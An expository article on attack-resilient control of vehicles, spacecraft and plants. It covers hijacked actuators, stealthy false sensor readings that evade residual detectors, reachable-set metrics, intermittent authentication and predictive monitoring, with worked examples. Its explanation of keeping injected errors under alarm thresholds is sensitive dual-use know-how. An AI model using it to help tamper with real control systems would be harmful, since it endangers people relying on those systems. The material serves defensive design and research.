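- The eigenvalues of *A*, which describe how the system moves when left alone, must all have a real part of zero. If the system's own motion grows, it can outrun a limited control. If it dies away, it drags the system back from distant targets.
- There must be no real eigenvector of the transpose of *A* along which *Z* offers a push in only one direction or none at all.

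The middle condition rules out most real systems. It is looser if the system only has to return to its equilibrium, because in that case motion that dies away helps and only motion that grows is a problem.

If the remaining actuators can match every hostile push with control authority to spare in every direction in which they act, the attacked system is resilient exactly when the intact system was controllable. It can still reach every target it could reach before the attack, but more slowly.

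However, a system that can still reach its target eventually may not stay safe on the way. The car approaching the lorry had 3 of its 8 units of braking in reserve. If an attacker drives its electric motor forwards with 3 units, that reserve is gone. With 4 units, the car hits the lorry, although its brakes are still twice as strong as the motor. Bouvier and Ornik left avoiding dangerous states to future work.

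### How many actuators are enough?

The test becomes much simpler for a driftless system, one that stays where it is when its actuators stop, so that *A* is zero. Bouvier and Ornik (2020), in *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems*, analysed the case in which both sides have limited energy, meaning a limit on the total squared input over the whole trip. The system is then resilient if and only if

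*BB*ᵀ − *CC*ᵀ ≻ 0.

The symbol ≻ 0 means that the matrix is positive definite, which here means that the controller is stronger than the attacker in every direction. In a time *T*, the controller can move the state along a direction *h* by √*T* ‖*B*ᵀ*h*‖, and the attacker can move it back by √*T* ‖*C*ᵀ*h*‖. If the controller can move the state farther than the attacker in every direction, it can eventually reach any target. The craft with three thrusters, one of them controlled by the attacker, passes the test because 2 − 1 = 1 is positive. It would fail with only two thrusters, since 1 − 1 = 0.

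A driftless system in *n* dimensions needs at least 2*n* + 1 actuators to survive the loss of any one of them (Bouvier, 2023, *Understanding resilience*). The axes can be rescaled so that all the actuators together are equally strong in every direction, with a squared strength of 1. The squared strengths of the individual actuators then add up to *n*. An actuator with a squared strength of 1/2 or more could match all the others combined along its own line, so each must be below 1/2. It takes more than 2*n* numbers below 1/2 to add up to *n*.

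Bouvier gives a design that meets this minimum for a craft moving in a plane. The design has two identical thrusters along each axis and a fifth, weaker one along the diagonal. If an attacker takes one of the paired thrusters, its twin cancels it, and the other three can still move the craft in any direction. If the attacker takes the diagonal thruster, the two pairs overpower it.

But the count depends on the energy limit. Most real actuators instead have a maximum output at each moment, and under that limit four thrusters are enough in two dimensions. Suppose the thrusters act along lines 45 degrees apart, each with a maximum output of 1 unit. If an attacker takes one, the thrusters on the two neighbouring lines can together provide 1.41 units against it, which leaves 0.41 units along the hijacked line and more across it.

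The energy test can also be too lenient. One controlled thruster with a strength of 1.5 passes against two hijacked thrusters with a strength of 1 each, because 2.25 − 2 is positive. But the hijacked thrusters can push with 2 units at once, which the controlled one cannot counter. Bouvier, Xu and Ornik (2021), in *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems*, switched to momentary limits because these are more common in applications, and cautioned that most of the earlier conditions do not carry over directly. A designer should therefore test whether *CW* fits inside *BU* with a margin before relying on a count of actuators.

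### How much slower does the system get?

A drone that can still reach its landing site may run out of battery on the way. Bouvier and colleagues therefore defined quantitative resilience as

*r* = the smallest value, over all trips, of *T*ₙ/*T*ₘ.

Here *T*ₙ is the shortest time for the trip with every actuator working, and *T*ₘ is the shortest time when the attacker does everything possible to prolong it. A ratio of 1 means the attack does not lengthen the trip. The driftless craft with three thrusters has a ratio of 1/3. If the attacker can prevent arrival altogether, *T*ₘ is infinite and the ratio is zero.

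Calculating *r* directly means solving four nested optimisation problems. For a driftless system that has lost one actuator, Bouvier and colleagues reduced these to a single linear problem. The worst trip runs along the hijacked actuator's line, so searching the other directions is unnecessary.

Systems with drift are harder. In Bouvier and Ornik's 2022 simulation of three heated offices, a worker who took over the door and window of one room could make the rooms take up to 2.6 times as long to reach the target temperature from one particular starting point. Taking over the central heating and cooling instead raised that to as much as 4.7 times.

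Bouvier and Ornik also published a formula meant to cover every starting point, from which they concluded that these delays could reach factors of 6 and 10. The formula is wrong because it uses the larger of two expressions as a lower bound on *r*, while their proof supports only the smaller. For the three-thruster craft in a system that drifts back to its target by itself, *ẋ* = −*x* + thrust, the formula gives a value of at least 1, which would mean no delay. Close to the target, however, the attacked craft takes almost three times as long as an intact one. The delays are therefore not guaranteed to stay within factors of 6 and 10.

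### A fighter jet with a hostile control surface

In the same 2022 paper, Bouvier and Ornik applied the theory to ADMIRE, a simulation model of a fighter jet, at Mach 0.3 and an altitude of 2,000 metres. They checked whether the other actuators could counteract anything a given actuator might do. This was true for every actuator except the two that swivel the engine's thrust, one for pitch and one for yaw. Each of these has more effect on its own axis than all the other actuators combined, so an attacker who took control of either could overpower the pilot.

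Even with a less powerful actuator hijacked, the jet fails the conditions for resilience because some of its motions grow on their own. This failure means little here, because the conditions concern recovery from any state and the linear model is accurate only near steady flight. Bouvier and Ornik therefore calculated what the jet could still do within 0.2 seconds if an attacker controlled its right outboard elevon, a movable surface on the trailing edge of the wing. The jet could change its roll rate by up to 1.2 radians per second (about 69 degrees per second) in either direction.

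They also supposed that the elevon jerked as the pilot lost control of it, leaving the jet rolling at 0.44 radians per second. In the projection onto roll angle and roll rate, steady flight came within reach after 0.16 seconds. At 0.5 radians per second, the same projection still showed that the jet could recover, but the check in all nine state variables could not confirm that it could do so within the 0.2 seconds. A margin display that plots only two variables can therefore show a recovery that the other seven do not allow. All of these results were calculated on a model, not measured in flight.

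### The Nauka misfire

On 29 July 2021 a software fault affected the International Space Station much as an attacker taking over an actuator would. About three hours after the Russian laboratory module Nauka docked, its thrusters started firing to pull it away from the station while it was still attached. The Russian space agency blamed a brief software failure that led to "a direct command" to start the engines, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021). Nobody could switch the thrusters off, because Nauka accepted commands only from ground stations in Russia and its next pass over one was about 70 minutes away.

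The gyroscopes that normally hold the station steady were too weak to resist, so controllers fired the thrusters of another Russian module, Zvezda, against Nauka's. Nauka stuck out from its docking port and had more leverage. Astronomy's *International Space Station saved from out-of-control spin* (2021) quoted the NASA flight director, Zebulon Scoville, as saying the station had "brought a knife to a gun fight". Controllers then added the thrusters of a docked Progress cargo ship, which enlarged *B* in the theory's terms. Nauka's thrusters stopped soon afterwards, apparently because they had run out of propellant, so it is unclear whether the enlarged *B* would have been enough.

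Accounts of how long the station was out of control differ because they measure different things. Bouvier and Ornik say that it lost control of its attitude for 45 minutes, while Bouvier's later overview says 15. According to Astronomy's timeline, the station began to drift at 12:34 Eastern time, and mission control declared a loss of attitude control at 12:42. Control returned at 13:29, 47 minutes after the declaration and 55 after the drift began. The 15 minutes is how long the thrusters fired, according to a New York Times interview with Scoville that the NZ Herald republished. Odyssey, a contractor whose engineers worked on the recovery, says the thrusters fired for about 20 minutes.

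The station turned through about 540 degrees at no more than 0.56 degrees per second, which takes at least 16 minutes, so it was still turning after a 15-minute burn had ended. A margin calculation that stopped when the hostile input stopped would have missed most of the incident.

People have also deliberately taken over actuators. Bouvier cites the Maroochy sewage system in Australia, where a disgruntled former employee took remote control of valves and released a million litres of sewage into a hotel, a park and a river.

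### Attacks on connected cars

Recent tests on cars cover attacks that corrupt a command on its way to the motor or brakes. These attacks have the same effect as a hostile actuator because they add an unwanted acceleration to the one the controller commanded. The tests from 2025 and 2026 described here are all simulations.

Vyas and Dey (2025), in *Secure Control of Connected and Autonomous Electrified Vehicles Under Adversarial Cyber-Attacks*, simulated an electric car following another. The following car receives the leader's acceleration by radio and adds it to its own command, so an attacker who falsifies this value makes it speed up into the car ahead. The attacker also falsifies the battery current reading, which changes how much power the motor gets. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, to train a defender that adds a correcting command of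 up to 10 metres per second squared in either direction. Under a false acceleration of 10 metres per second squared and a false current of 2 amperes, the car entered the unsafe zone without the defender but kept close to its normal gap with it.

Vyas and Dey then increased the attacks to find the limit. As the false acceleration rose from 11 towards 16, the defender's command saturated at −10, so it could brake no harder. The car kept a safe distance up to 15, but above that the gap became too small. For the false battery current, the limit was 40 amperes.

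The defender could withstand an attack of 15 metres per second squared with a correction of only 10 because the car's ordinary controller also reacts when the gap shrinks. With the settings that Vyas and Dey used, that controller would balance a constant excess of 5 once the car was about 7 metres closer than intended. So between saturation and failure, the car lost following distance because the correction could not fully cancel the attack. A real car's correction would probably saturate sooner, since few tyres can brake at 10 metres per second squared, even on a dry road. The defender also had an accurate, uncorrupted model of what the leading car was doing, which a real defender may lack.

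*Event-Driven Safe and Resilient Control of Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attack that adds a false input to a car's acceleration command. The input swings back and forth and grows exponentially while the car pulls out from behind a slow vehicle into a lane where a human is driving unpredictably. The controller estimates the attack from the error in the car's speed and subtracts the estimate from its command. The correction grows stronger the longer the error persists. With this correction, the car completed the lane change safely in about 6.5 seconds. An earlier controller without it violated the safety distance after about 2.2 seconds and abandoned the manoeuvre at about 4.3 seconds.

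The result shows that a controller can compensate for an attack without measuring it directly, but not that a car can withstand an attack that grows without limit. The false input on the lane-changing car starts at 5 metres per second squared, while the car can accelerate at no more than 3.3, so the motor cannot cancel the attack when it brakes the car at full strength. Zhang and colleagues calculate a safe command within the car's limits but then add the correction, which is not limited. Their proof also assumes that the safety calculation always has a solution, but an attacker with enough authority can prevent this. They left the behaviour of real actuators, sensor noise and delays to future work.

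### When the defender is wrong, late or blind

Bouvier and Ornik's guarantees depend on the defender knowing the system exactly, responding immediately and seeing what every hijacked actuator is doing, all of which an attack can undermine.

Errors in the model matter more than usual because the controller works with a small difference between two large forces. Suppose the two thrusters still under control are worn and deliver 1.5 units together instead of 2. This loss of a quarter of their thrust halves the net authority against the hijacked thruster, from 1 to 0.5, and the driftless trip takes six times as long as normal instead of three. If they deliver only 1 unit, the net authority is zero. The linear theory also does not extend easily to vehicles whose behaviour changes with their state, because the proof of Hájek's theorem relies on linearity.

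A late response can be worse than none. Suppose the craft is holding its position by cancelling an attacker's forward push of 1 unit, and the attacker suddenly reverses that push. Until the controller reacts, its own push adds to the attacker's, and together they drive the craft backwards with 2 units of thrust. If each unit of thrust gives a speed of 1 metre per second and the delay is half a second, the craft is a metre out of place before the correction begins, and the attacker can then reverse again. In space, where thrust changes the speed rather than setting it, the craft also picks up speed during each delay that the controller then has to remove. The safety limits therefore need a buffer that grows with the delay.

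Bouvier tested a response to this problem in a 2023 simulation of one satellite inspecting another. An attacker controlled one of the inspecting satellite's thrusters, and the satellite's controller acted on information delayed by a constant amount. The controller used a model to predict the current state from the delayed one, and the satellite followed its route past four viewpoints. The prediction reduces the error from the delay but cannot remove it, because it cannot include what the attacker has done since the last reading.

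A defender who cannot see the hostile output may still be able to steer the system to its target. The three-thruster craft can push towards its target with the two thrusters it still controls, which leaves a net push of at least 1 unit in that direction. Holding still is harder, because the controller can respond to each hostile push only after the push has moved the craft. For more complicated systems, Bouvier and colleagues report that a controller with access to the hostile inputs does considerably better than a conventional robust controller, which has to allow for disturbances it cannot measure and works well only if they are small.

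False readings are more dangerous than missing ones. Suppose the hijacked thruster pushes backwards with 1 unit while its sensor reports 1 unit forwards. The controller's target is a net push of 1 unit forwards, so it calculates that the hijacked thruster is already providing this and commands nothing from the other two. The craft travels backwards as fast as it should be going forwards, although the other two thrusters have enough thrust to overcome the hijacked one. The position residual would soon expose the error, unless the attacker has also falsified the position readings.

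## How far can a false sensor reading move the system without an alarm?

An attacker who falsifies position readings has to keep each one close to what the vehicle's model predicts, or the detector raises an alarm. But small errors can add up over successive readings.

How far errors from false sensor readings add up depends mainly on how the system behaves without correction. An error in the estimated temperature of a room fades, because the room drifts back towards the outside temperature. An error in a drone's estimated position persists, because only the controller brings the drone back to its route, and the controller uses the false position.

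### From a reading to an alarm

*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) sets out the usual sequence of calculations for a linear system. An estimator, normally a Kalman filter, predicts the next state, then corrects that prediction by adding the residuals multiplied by a gain. The gain is lower when the sensors are noisier.

The detector then condenses the residuals of all the sensors into one number,

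*z* = *r*ᵀΣ⁻¹*r*.

Here *r* is the list of residuals, and the matrix Σ describes how much they normally vary. Because of Σ, a one-metre discrepancy counts for more from a precise sensor than from a crude one. The alarm sounds when *z* exceeds a threshold *α*. If the noise is Gaussian, *z* follows a chi-squared distribution, so the designer can calculate how often each threshold will produce a false alarm.

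An attacker who controls all the sensors and knows the estimator can calculate its prediction. The attacker then submits that prediction plus a small deviation, so the residual equals the deviation. As long as the deviation stays within the alarm threshold, the attacker determines how the estimate is corrected, instead of the real measurements.

### A worked example

Take a system with one state variable *x* and no noise. At each step it moves to *ax* + *u*, where *u* is the command, and the estimator applies the same rule to its estimate and adds *K* times the residual. Subtracting the estimate from the true state gives the estimation error *e*:

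*e*[*k*+1] = *a* · *e*[*k*] − *K* · *r*[*k*], with |*r*| ≤ *τ*.

The number *a* is the share of an error that remains at the next step. If the gain *K* is 0.5 and the threshold *τ* is 0.2, the attacker can add at most *Kτ* = 0.1 to the error at each step. If *a* is 0.9, a tenth of the existing error disappears at each step. At an error of 1.0, that loss equals the 0.1 the attacker can add, so the error never exceeds 1.0. In general, the limit is *Kτ*/(1 − *a*). If *a* is 1, none of the error disappears, and it can grow by 0.1 at every step without limit.

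| Value of *a* | Error after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 116 | 13,780 |

If the controller holds the estimate at zero, the true state equals the error, so the vehicle itself moves by the same amount. For the car with a 15-metre margin in front of the lorry, an error that cannot exceed one metre leaves at least 14 metres, and a safety filter could allow for that error in advance. If *a* is 1, no fixed allowance is enough. It then makes more sense to measure the margin in time. At 0.1 metres per step, the attack uses up the 15 metres in 150 steps.

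The false reading can differ from the true value by much more than the threshold. When *a* is 0.9 and the error has reached 1.0, the attacker is reporting a value 1.2 away from the true one, six times the threshold. The alarm stays silent because the detector compares the reading with the prediction, and the attack has already shifted the prediction. At the start of the attack, the same false reading would have produced a residual of 1.2 and triggered the alarm immediately.

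Some detectors add up residuals over time. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists six common designs. One of them, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector, subtracts a fixed allowance from each residual and accumulates the rest. With an allowance of 0.05, the attacker in the example could sustain a residual of only 0.05. If *a* is 0.9, this lowers the sustained error from 1.0 to 0.25. If *a* is 1, the error still grows without limit, but at a quarter of the rate.

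### The stealthy reachable set

*Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems* (Murguia, Shames and colleagues, 2018) defines the stealthy reachable set as all the states an attacker can drive the system into without crossing the threshold, while ordinary disturbances also act on it. In the noise-free example with *a* at 0.9 and the estimate held at zero, this set is the interval from −1 to 1. With several state variables, the exact set is usually too hard to compute, so Murguia and colleagues enclose it in an ellipsoid, which a computer can find efficiently.

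This definition covers attacks that cause no alarms at all. Such an attack may look suspicious because a detector for Gaussian noise normally produces false alarms at a steady rate, and these stop when the attack begins. Hashemi and colleagues therefore also studied "hidden" attacks, which trigger alarms exactly as often as noise does. The chi-squared detector doesn't limit the size of the residual during an alarm, so an attacker can use these alarms to push the system anywhere if operators dismiss them all as false. Operators should therefore record the size of the residual at each alarm as well as how often alarms occur.

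### When the deviation has no limit

Khazraei and Pajic (2023) proved in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* that no detector can catch the attack in a large class of systems, including nonlinear ones. This applies even to detectors more sophisticated than the fixed-rule ones described so far. According to Pajic's summary in *Securing Autonomy for Contested World*, an attacker can cause an arbitrarily large deviation with an arbitrarily small trace if the system meets two conditions.

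- With the controller running, two copies of the system that start in different states and meet the same disturbances converge exponentially.
- With identical commands and no feedback, two copies that start almost in the same state can end up any distance apart.

An attack is *ε*-stealthy if, however long it lasts, no detector's chance of raising an alarm exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than *ε*. If *ε* is 0.01, a detector with a 2% false-alarm rate would catch the attack at most 3% of the time.

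The proof uses an imaginary vehicle that starts a tiny distance from the real one. The attacker feeds the controller the readings that the imaginary vehicle would produce. The controller steers the imaginary vehicle well, so its readings soon match those of an unattacked vehicle. The real vehicle receives the same commands, but it drifts away because they are corrections for the imaginary vehicle.

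Suppose *a* is 1.1, the initial gap is 0.001, and the controller halves any deviation at each step. After 100 steps, the real vehicle is 13.8 units from the imaginary one, while the discrepancy in the readings, which began at 0.001, has halved a hundred times. Waiting longer does not help the detector, because nearly all the evidence came at the start. Khazraei and Pajic also proved that if the estimator is part of such a converging loop, its estimates return to what they would have been without the attack, so an operator's display would look normal.

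Any vehicle that falls over or diverges without active control meets the second condition, and so does a spacecraft. If two identical spacecraft receive the same commands but differ in speed by one centimetre per second, they are 36 metres apart after an hour, and the gap keeps growing. With two cars or aeroplanes, drag evens out the speeds and the gap stops growing. In that case the attacker has to maintain a small residual at every step, as in the example where *a* = 1, but the deviation can still grow without limit if the alarm threshold is fixed.

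The theorem assumes that the attacker controls every sensor, but one uncompromised sensor may not be enough to stop the drift. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jovanov and Pajic, 2017) shows that, in a linear system with a standard detector, the error can grow without limit if and only if the attacker can cause a kind of error that does not die out by itself and that only the compromised sensors would register.

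Checking a car's position against a speedometer the attacker hasn't tampered with limits how fast a false position can drift but not how far, because the speedometer's reading doesn't depend on where the car is. TAS-S's cross-check of satellite positions may have the same weakness, because the cameras and laser scanner in its bench test measured movement, not absolute position. A camera that recognises landmarks on a map would limit how far the position can drift, as long as the attacker cannot falsify its readings too.

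### Controllers that rely on learned perception

Many vehicles now use a neural network to work out their position from camera images. Most research on attacking such networks looks for small changes to an image that make the network misread it. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, point out that an attacker who controls the camera feed has no reason to keep the changes small.

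In one example, an attacker shifts the images used by a lane-keeping car sideways by a gradually increasing amount. Each image looks like an ordinary view of the road from a slightly different place. The network interprets it correctly, so a more accurate network would not help. The controller steers to centre the car according to the shifted images, which takes the car out of its lane.

Khazraei and colleagues found that a controller that corrects deviations faster makes the attack easier to hide, because it brings the false readings back to normal sooner. A vehicle that diverges faster without control also reaches the unsafe region sooner, which gives the attack less time to fail. Designers normally want rapid correction, however, and slowing the controller down to make attacks more visible would also make the vehicle worse at handling wind and bends.

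Such an attack would be hard to carry out. The attacker has to replace the images inside the system, for example by altering the camera's software, because physical tricks on the road are unlikely to produce the right picture at every moment. The false images may also have to match the readings from other sensors, such as the gyroscopes. If the attacker cannot estimate the vehicle's true state and the vehicle's dynamics are nonlinear, the attack becomes easier to detect the further it pushes the vehicle.

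Comparing cameras with other sensors is not a complete defence, though. In tests published in 2022, Pajic and colleagues added false points to laser scanner data, lining them up with a real car in the camera image. Corrupting a few frames was enough to make the tracking software predict a dangerous situation. The attack also worked in a simulator on Baidu's Apollo, an industrial driving system. Pajic's group has since worked on software that checks whether perceived objects are consistent with one another in space and over time.

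### Volume, distance and number of channels

Designers need metrics to compare one system with another. Anand and colleagues divide the available ones into those that measure how much damage a stealthy attacker could do and those that measure how much of the system the attacker would have to control.

Murguia and colleagues proposed measuring damage by the volume of the stealthy reachable set and by its distance from the critical states, which would endanger the system. In practice they calculate both for an ellipsoid that encloses the set. If the distance is positive, no stealthy attack can reach a critical state, while a negative distance means that the ellipsoid overlaps the critical region.

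A 2018 simulation tested the metrics on a system with three state variables and one sensor for each. The critical region begins where the first variable falls to −15.

| Sensors under attack | Distance to critical states | Volume (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.07 | 151 |
| 2 | 4.20 | 454 |
| 3 | 8.60 | 219 |
| 1 and 2 | −2.38 | 953 |
| 1 and 3 | 6.85 | 280 |
| 2 and 3 | −6.67 | 2,063 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −23.01 | 4,300 |

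If the budget allows for protecting only one sensor, it should be sensor 2. The attacker can then control at most sensors 1 and 3, and the distance stays positive at 6.85. Protecting sensor 1 or sensor 3 instead leaves a pair with a negative distance. Checking the sensors one at a time would have missed these pairs, because no single sensor gives the attacker access to the critical region.

Volume and distance can favor protecting different sensors. If the budget covers two sensors, Murguia and colleagues recommend protecting 2 and 3, which leaves the attacker with the smallest volume of reachable states. Protecting 1 and 2 instead would leave a larger volume, but those states would stay slightly farther from the critical region, at a distance of 8.60 rather than 8.07. Distance is the better guide if the aim is to avoid a crash. Volume also mixes units, as the control authority index does,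 so it can't be used to compare different systems.

Later work used the same metrics to design vehicles. In *Attack-Resilient Design for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Murguia and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who falsifies radar readings of the distance and relative speed of the car ahead in a platoon, a line of cars that follow one another closely and exchange data by radio. They chose the estimator, detector and controller together to keep the reachable set small and away from critical states, such as a gap that is too short, while still requiring the cars to follow smoothly when there is no attack. They tested the design in simulation.

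The remaining metric counts the channels (sensor or actuator signals) that an attacker has to control to stay hidden. Anand and colleagues give the example of an electric motor that reports its speed and torque. Each speed has a maximum possible torque, so an attacker who falsifies only the speed may produce an impossible combination. The attacker has to falsify the torque as well to avoid an alarm.

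In a model of a power grid, the review finds that an attacker needs two channels to hide an attack on one generator and six to hide an attack on another. Anand and colleagues treat attacks that need fewer channels as more likely. That is reasonable if each channel needs a separate break-in, but on many vehicles one compromised data bus gives access to several sensors.

### Checking only some of the messages

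A message authentication code, a short string of bits that only a holder of a secret key can produce, can stop an attacker who alters messages between the sensors and the controller. But messages on a basic CAN bus, the network inside most cars, carry only 64 bits of data, so adding a code to every message may leave too little time to send them all.

Jovanov and Pajic proved that authenticating sensor readings only occasionally is enough to restore a bound on the error an attacker can cause without an alarm. An authenticated reading is true, so its residual reveals any accumulated error, and the attacker must reduce that error before each check to avoid detection. In general, the system must authenticate readings at several steps in a row. The number of steps needed is at most the number of independent ways an error can persist or grow by itself.

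In the example with *a* = 1, the residual equals the error on an authenticated step, so the error must be no more than 0.2 then to avoid an alarm. If every 20th step is authenticated, the attacker can build the error up to 1.1 but must reduce it before the next authenticated step. The peak rises to 2.1 if every 40th step is authenticated, and there is no limit if no steps are.

This attacker knows when the checks will come. An attacker who does not know, and who will not risk an alarm, must always keep the error at or below 0.2. If each message had a 5% chance of being authenticated, pushing the error from 0.2 to 1.0 would carry about a one in three chance of detection, and holding it there for another 50 steps would raise that to 95%. An unpredictable schedule therefore gives much better protection for the same number of checks.

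In a 2017 simulation, Jovanov and Pajic applied the method to a vehicle that updates its position and speed 100 times a second. They allowed errors of up to 0.5 metres and 0.5 metres per second, and combined these into a single limit of 0.7.

| Checks | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
| None | Error can pass the limit after 4 steps (0.04 seconds) |
| Every 20 steps | Stays within the limit |
| Every 30 steps | Stays within the limit |
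| Every 35 steps | Can pass the limit |

Checking every 30 steps authenticates less than 3.4% of the messages. The combined limit is a little less strict than it appears, because it also allows a position error of 0.7 metres when the speed is correct. In another simulation, a car using its own sensors to follow another car needed two authenticated steps in every 20, or 10% of the messages. Pajic still includes intermittent authentication among his group's defences for platoons.

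Authentication proves that a message came from the right sensor and arrived unaltered, but not that the sensor's measurement was correct. A satellite navigation receiver that accepts a counterfeit signal will sign the false position with a valid code. For the drones over the Baltic, only an independent and trustworthy position fix could serve the same purpose as the authenticated message.

### How pessimistic are these numbers?

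These analyses usually assume that the attacker knows the vehicle's dynamics, the estimator and the detector's threshold, and can read every sensor. If a system is acceptable against this attacker, it is acceptable against weaker ones. Hashemi and colleagues make this argument in reply to the common objection that the assumption overestimates attackers, and compare it to designing buildings for a thousand-year earthquake.

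The attacker may also need less knowledge than the assumption suggests. Khazraei and Pajic showed that for a linear system, the attacker needs to know only how the state evolves and how the sensors measure it, not the controller or the filter gain. An attacker could probably measure a commercial drone's dynamics and sensor behavior by buying the same model.

Less accurate knowledge weakens an attack. In the example with *a* at 0.9, suppose the attacker's estimate of the error may be wrong by up to 0.1. To be sure of staying below the threshold of 0.2, the attacker has to aim for a residual of only 0.1. The error the attack can be expected to produce then falls from 1.0 to about 0.5.

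The ellipsoids are pessimistic for a different reason. They enclose the reachable set and can be much larger than it, so a negative distance does not prove that an attack could succeed. Murguia and colleagues make this point, but then treat the negative distances in their example as proof that stealthy attacks can reach the critical region.

A positive distance, however, is conclusive for the model. It therefore makes sense to start with the ellipsoid, which is quick to compute, and calculate more precisely only if the distance is negative. Hashemi and colleagues describe a geometric method that gives much tighter bounds. The looser ellipsoid method remains useful because it lets a designer adjust the controller and the estimator at the same time.

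Lowering the detector's threshold, *α*, shrinks the reachable set but causes more false alarms. For a detector with two sensors and Gaussian noise, the formula that Hashemi and colleagues use gives a false-alarm rate of e^(−*α*/2), and the largest residual that a stealthy attacker can use is proportional to √*α*. The figures below assume ten readings a second.

| False alarms | Threshold *α* | Largest hidden residual, √*α* |
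|---|---|---|
| One every 10 seconds | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| One every 100 seconds | 13.8 | 3.7 |
| One a day | 27.3 | 5.2 |

Allowing one false alarm every ten seconds instead of one a day gives an attacker about 42% less room to move the system undetected, but it causes 8,640 times as many false alarms. Operators would stop responding to them, and a drone that abandoned its satellite signal at every alarm would hardly navigate by satellite at all. Better models and less noisy sensors are a more promising way to limit the attacker, because they reduce the normal variation that can hide an attack.

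The 2025 review shows that much of the theory still rests on simplified cases. Most of the metrics apply to linear systems, and methods for nonlinear reachable sets handle only certain types of equations. Much of the literature also assumes that the attacker controls sensors or actuators, but not both. An attacker with full knowledge of the system and access to both can subtract the effect of the hostile commands from the readings. For example, the attacker could hijack a thruster and falsify the position readings to hide the resulting motion. Anand and colleagues note that such "covert" attacks are provably undetectable.

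The review recommends probabilistic risk metrics for attackers with imperfect knowledge. These metrics estimate how likely different amounts of damage are, given the attacker's uncertainty about the system, instead of considering a single worst case. A designer could then distinguish a disaster that requires perfect information from one that a moderately informed attacker could cause. However, the result depends on the designer's assumptions about the attacker, and there is little data to base them on. A low average risk would also be little reassurance against a military opponent who can study captured drones and try again every night.

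## How much time and distance remain before the limit is crossed?

Engineers have three main ways to measure how close a stealthy attack could be to pushing a system out of its controllable envelope. The simplest is the straight-line distance from the estimated state to the nearest unsafe state. The second divides this distance by the current rate of approach to give a time. The third, and most cautious, is the time to first contact. A computer centres the stealthy reachable set on the estimated state, moves it forward using a model of the system, and counts the time steps until the set touches an unsafe state.

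The car 40 metres from the lorry at 20 metres per second would reach it in two seconds, but it has to start braking within 0.75 seconds. The calculation should therefore use the distance to the edge of the envelope, which is 15 metres, instead of the distance to the lorry. An attack makes the remaining time harder to calculate. If the attacker could be hiding 3 metres of position error, the edge may be only 12 metres away, and the car could reach it in 0.6 seconds.

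### A reactor that appears to be getting safer

In *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021), Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues compared distance divided by rate with first contact in simulations of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. The plant is much slower than a drone but has the same kind of control loop. In each of three attacks, a slowly growing error in the readings led the controller to push the reactor towards its limits.

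When the attacker falsified the liquid level, the reactor filled until it overflowed. Distance over rate rose slightly during the attack, as if the plant were moving away from danger. The detector raised an alarm almost as the reactor overflowed. In the second attack, the plant was already lowering the reactor's pressure when the attacker falsified the pressure readings. The true pressure climbed to a dangerous level, while distance over rate again indicated that the plant was moving to safety. The same happened when the attacker falsified pressure, temperature and level together, but the damage came sooner. The detector missed the second and third attacks.

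Straight-line distance also fails, because it starts from the same false estimate. Dividing it by the rate does not reliably give the time remaining, since the rate is false too.

Before each attack, distance over rate was close to the time calculated from the plant's true state, while first contact was too pessimistic. As the attack progressed, the error in distance over rate grew, and the error in first contact shrank almost to zero. An operator could therefore display both estimates. The difference between them shows how much of the apparent margin depends on the sensor readings being correct.

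### The proximity score

To find the first contact quickly, Azzam and colleagues use Murguia and colleagues' method to calculate the enclosing ellipsoid in advance. While the plant runs, a model predicts its next 500 states, and the software centres the ellipsoid on each prediction in turn. The first step at which the ellipsoid touches a limit is *l*. In *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021), Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues turned this number into a proximity score:

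proximity = 1/(1 + *l*).

The score is 1 if the ellipsoid already touches a limit, and gets closer to zero the later the first contact comes. The plant's steps last 1.8 seconds.

| First contact, *l* | Time | Proximity score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | now | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 seconds | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.6 seconds | 0.33 |
| 250 | 7.5 minutes | 0.004 |
| 500 | 15 minutes | 0.002 |

The score depends on the length of a step, so scores from systems with different step lengths are not comparable. For the car, with ten steps a second, first contact in 0.6 seconds gives a score of 1/7, or about 0.14. In the chemical plant, the same score would mean about 11 seconds.

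Azzam and colleagues' suspicion metric is the proximity score multiplied by the share of the ellipsoid's volume beyond the limit. A low-level warning means that an attack could cause damage within 250 steps. A high-level warning requires *l* to be 2 or less and the suspicion metric to be at least 0.5. The metric cannot exceed 0.33 when *l* is 2, so a high-level warning actually requires contact now or at the next step.

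In two attacks simulated in 2021, the high-level warning came many hours before the damage.

| Event | Attack on level sensor | Attack on pressure sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begins | hour 30 | hour 70 |
| High-level warning | hour 48 | hour 75 |
| Damage | hour 67 | hour 88 |
| Time from warning to damage | 19 hours | 13 hours |

The warning meant that damage was possible within seconds, but the reactor lasted another 19 hours in one case and 13 in the other. The gap arises because the ellipsoid allows for an attack that has already run unnoticed for a long time and built up the largest error it can hide. The score therefore gives the earliest time at which damage could occur if such an attack were under way, not the actual time remaining.

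Because of this caution, the low-level warning in the level-sensor simulation was on most of the time before the attack began. Azzam and colleagues suggest responding to it by collecting evidence, such as access logs and the programs running on the controllers, and saving drastic measures for the high-level warning. That is sensible for a factory with staff to look at the logs, but a drone that treated every low-level warning as an emergency would rarely finish a mission.

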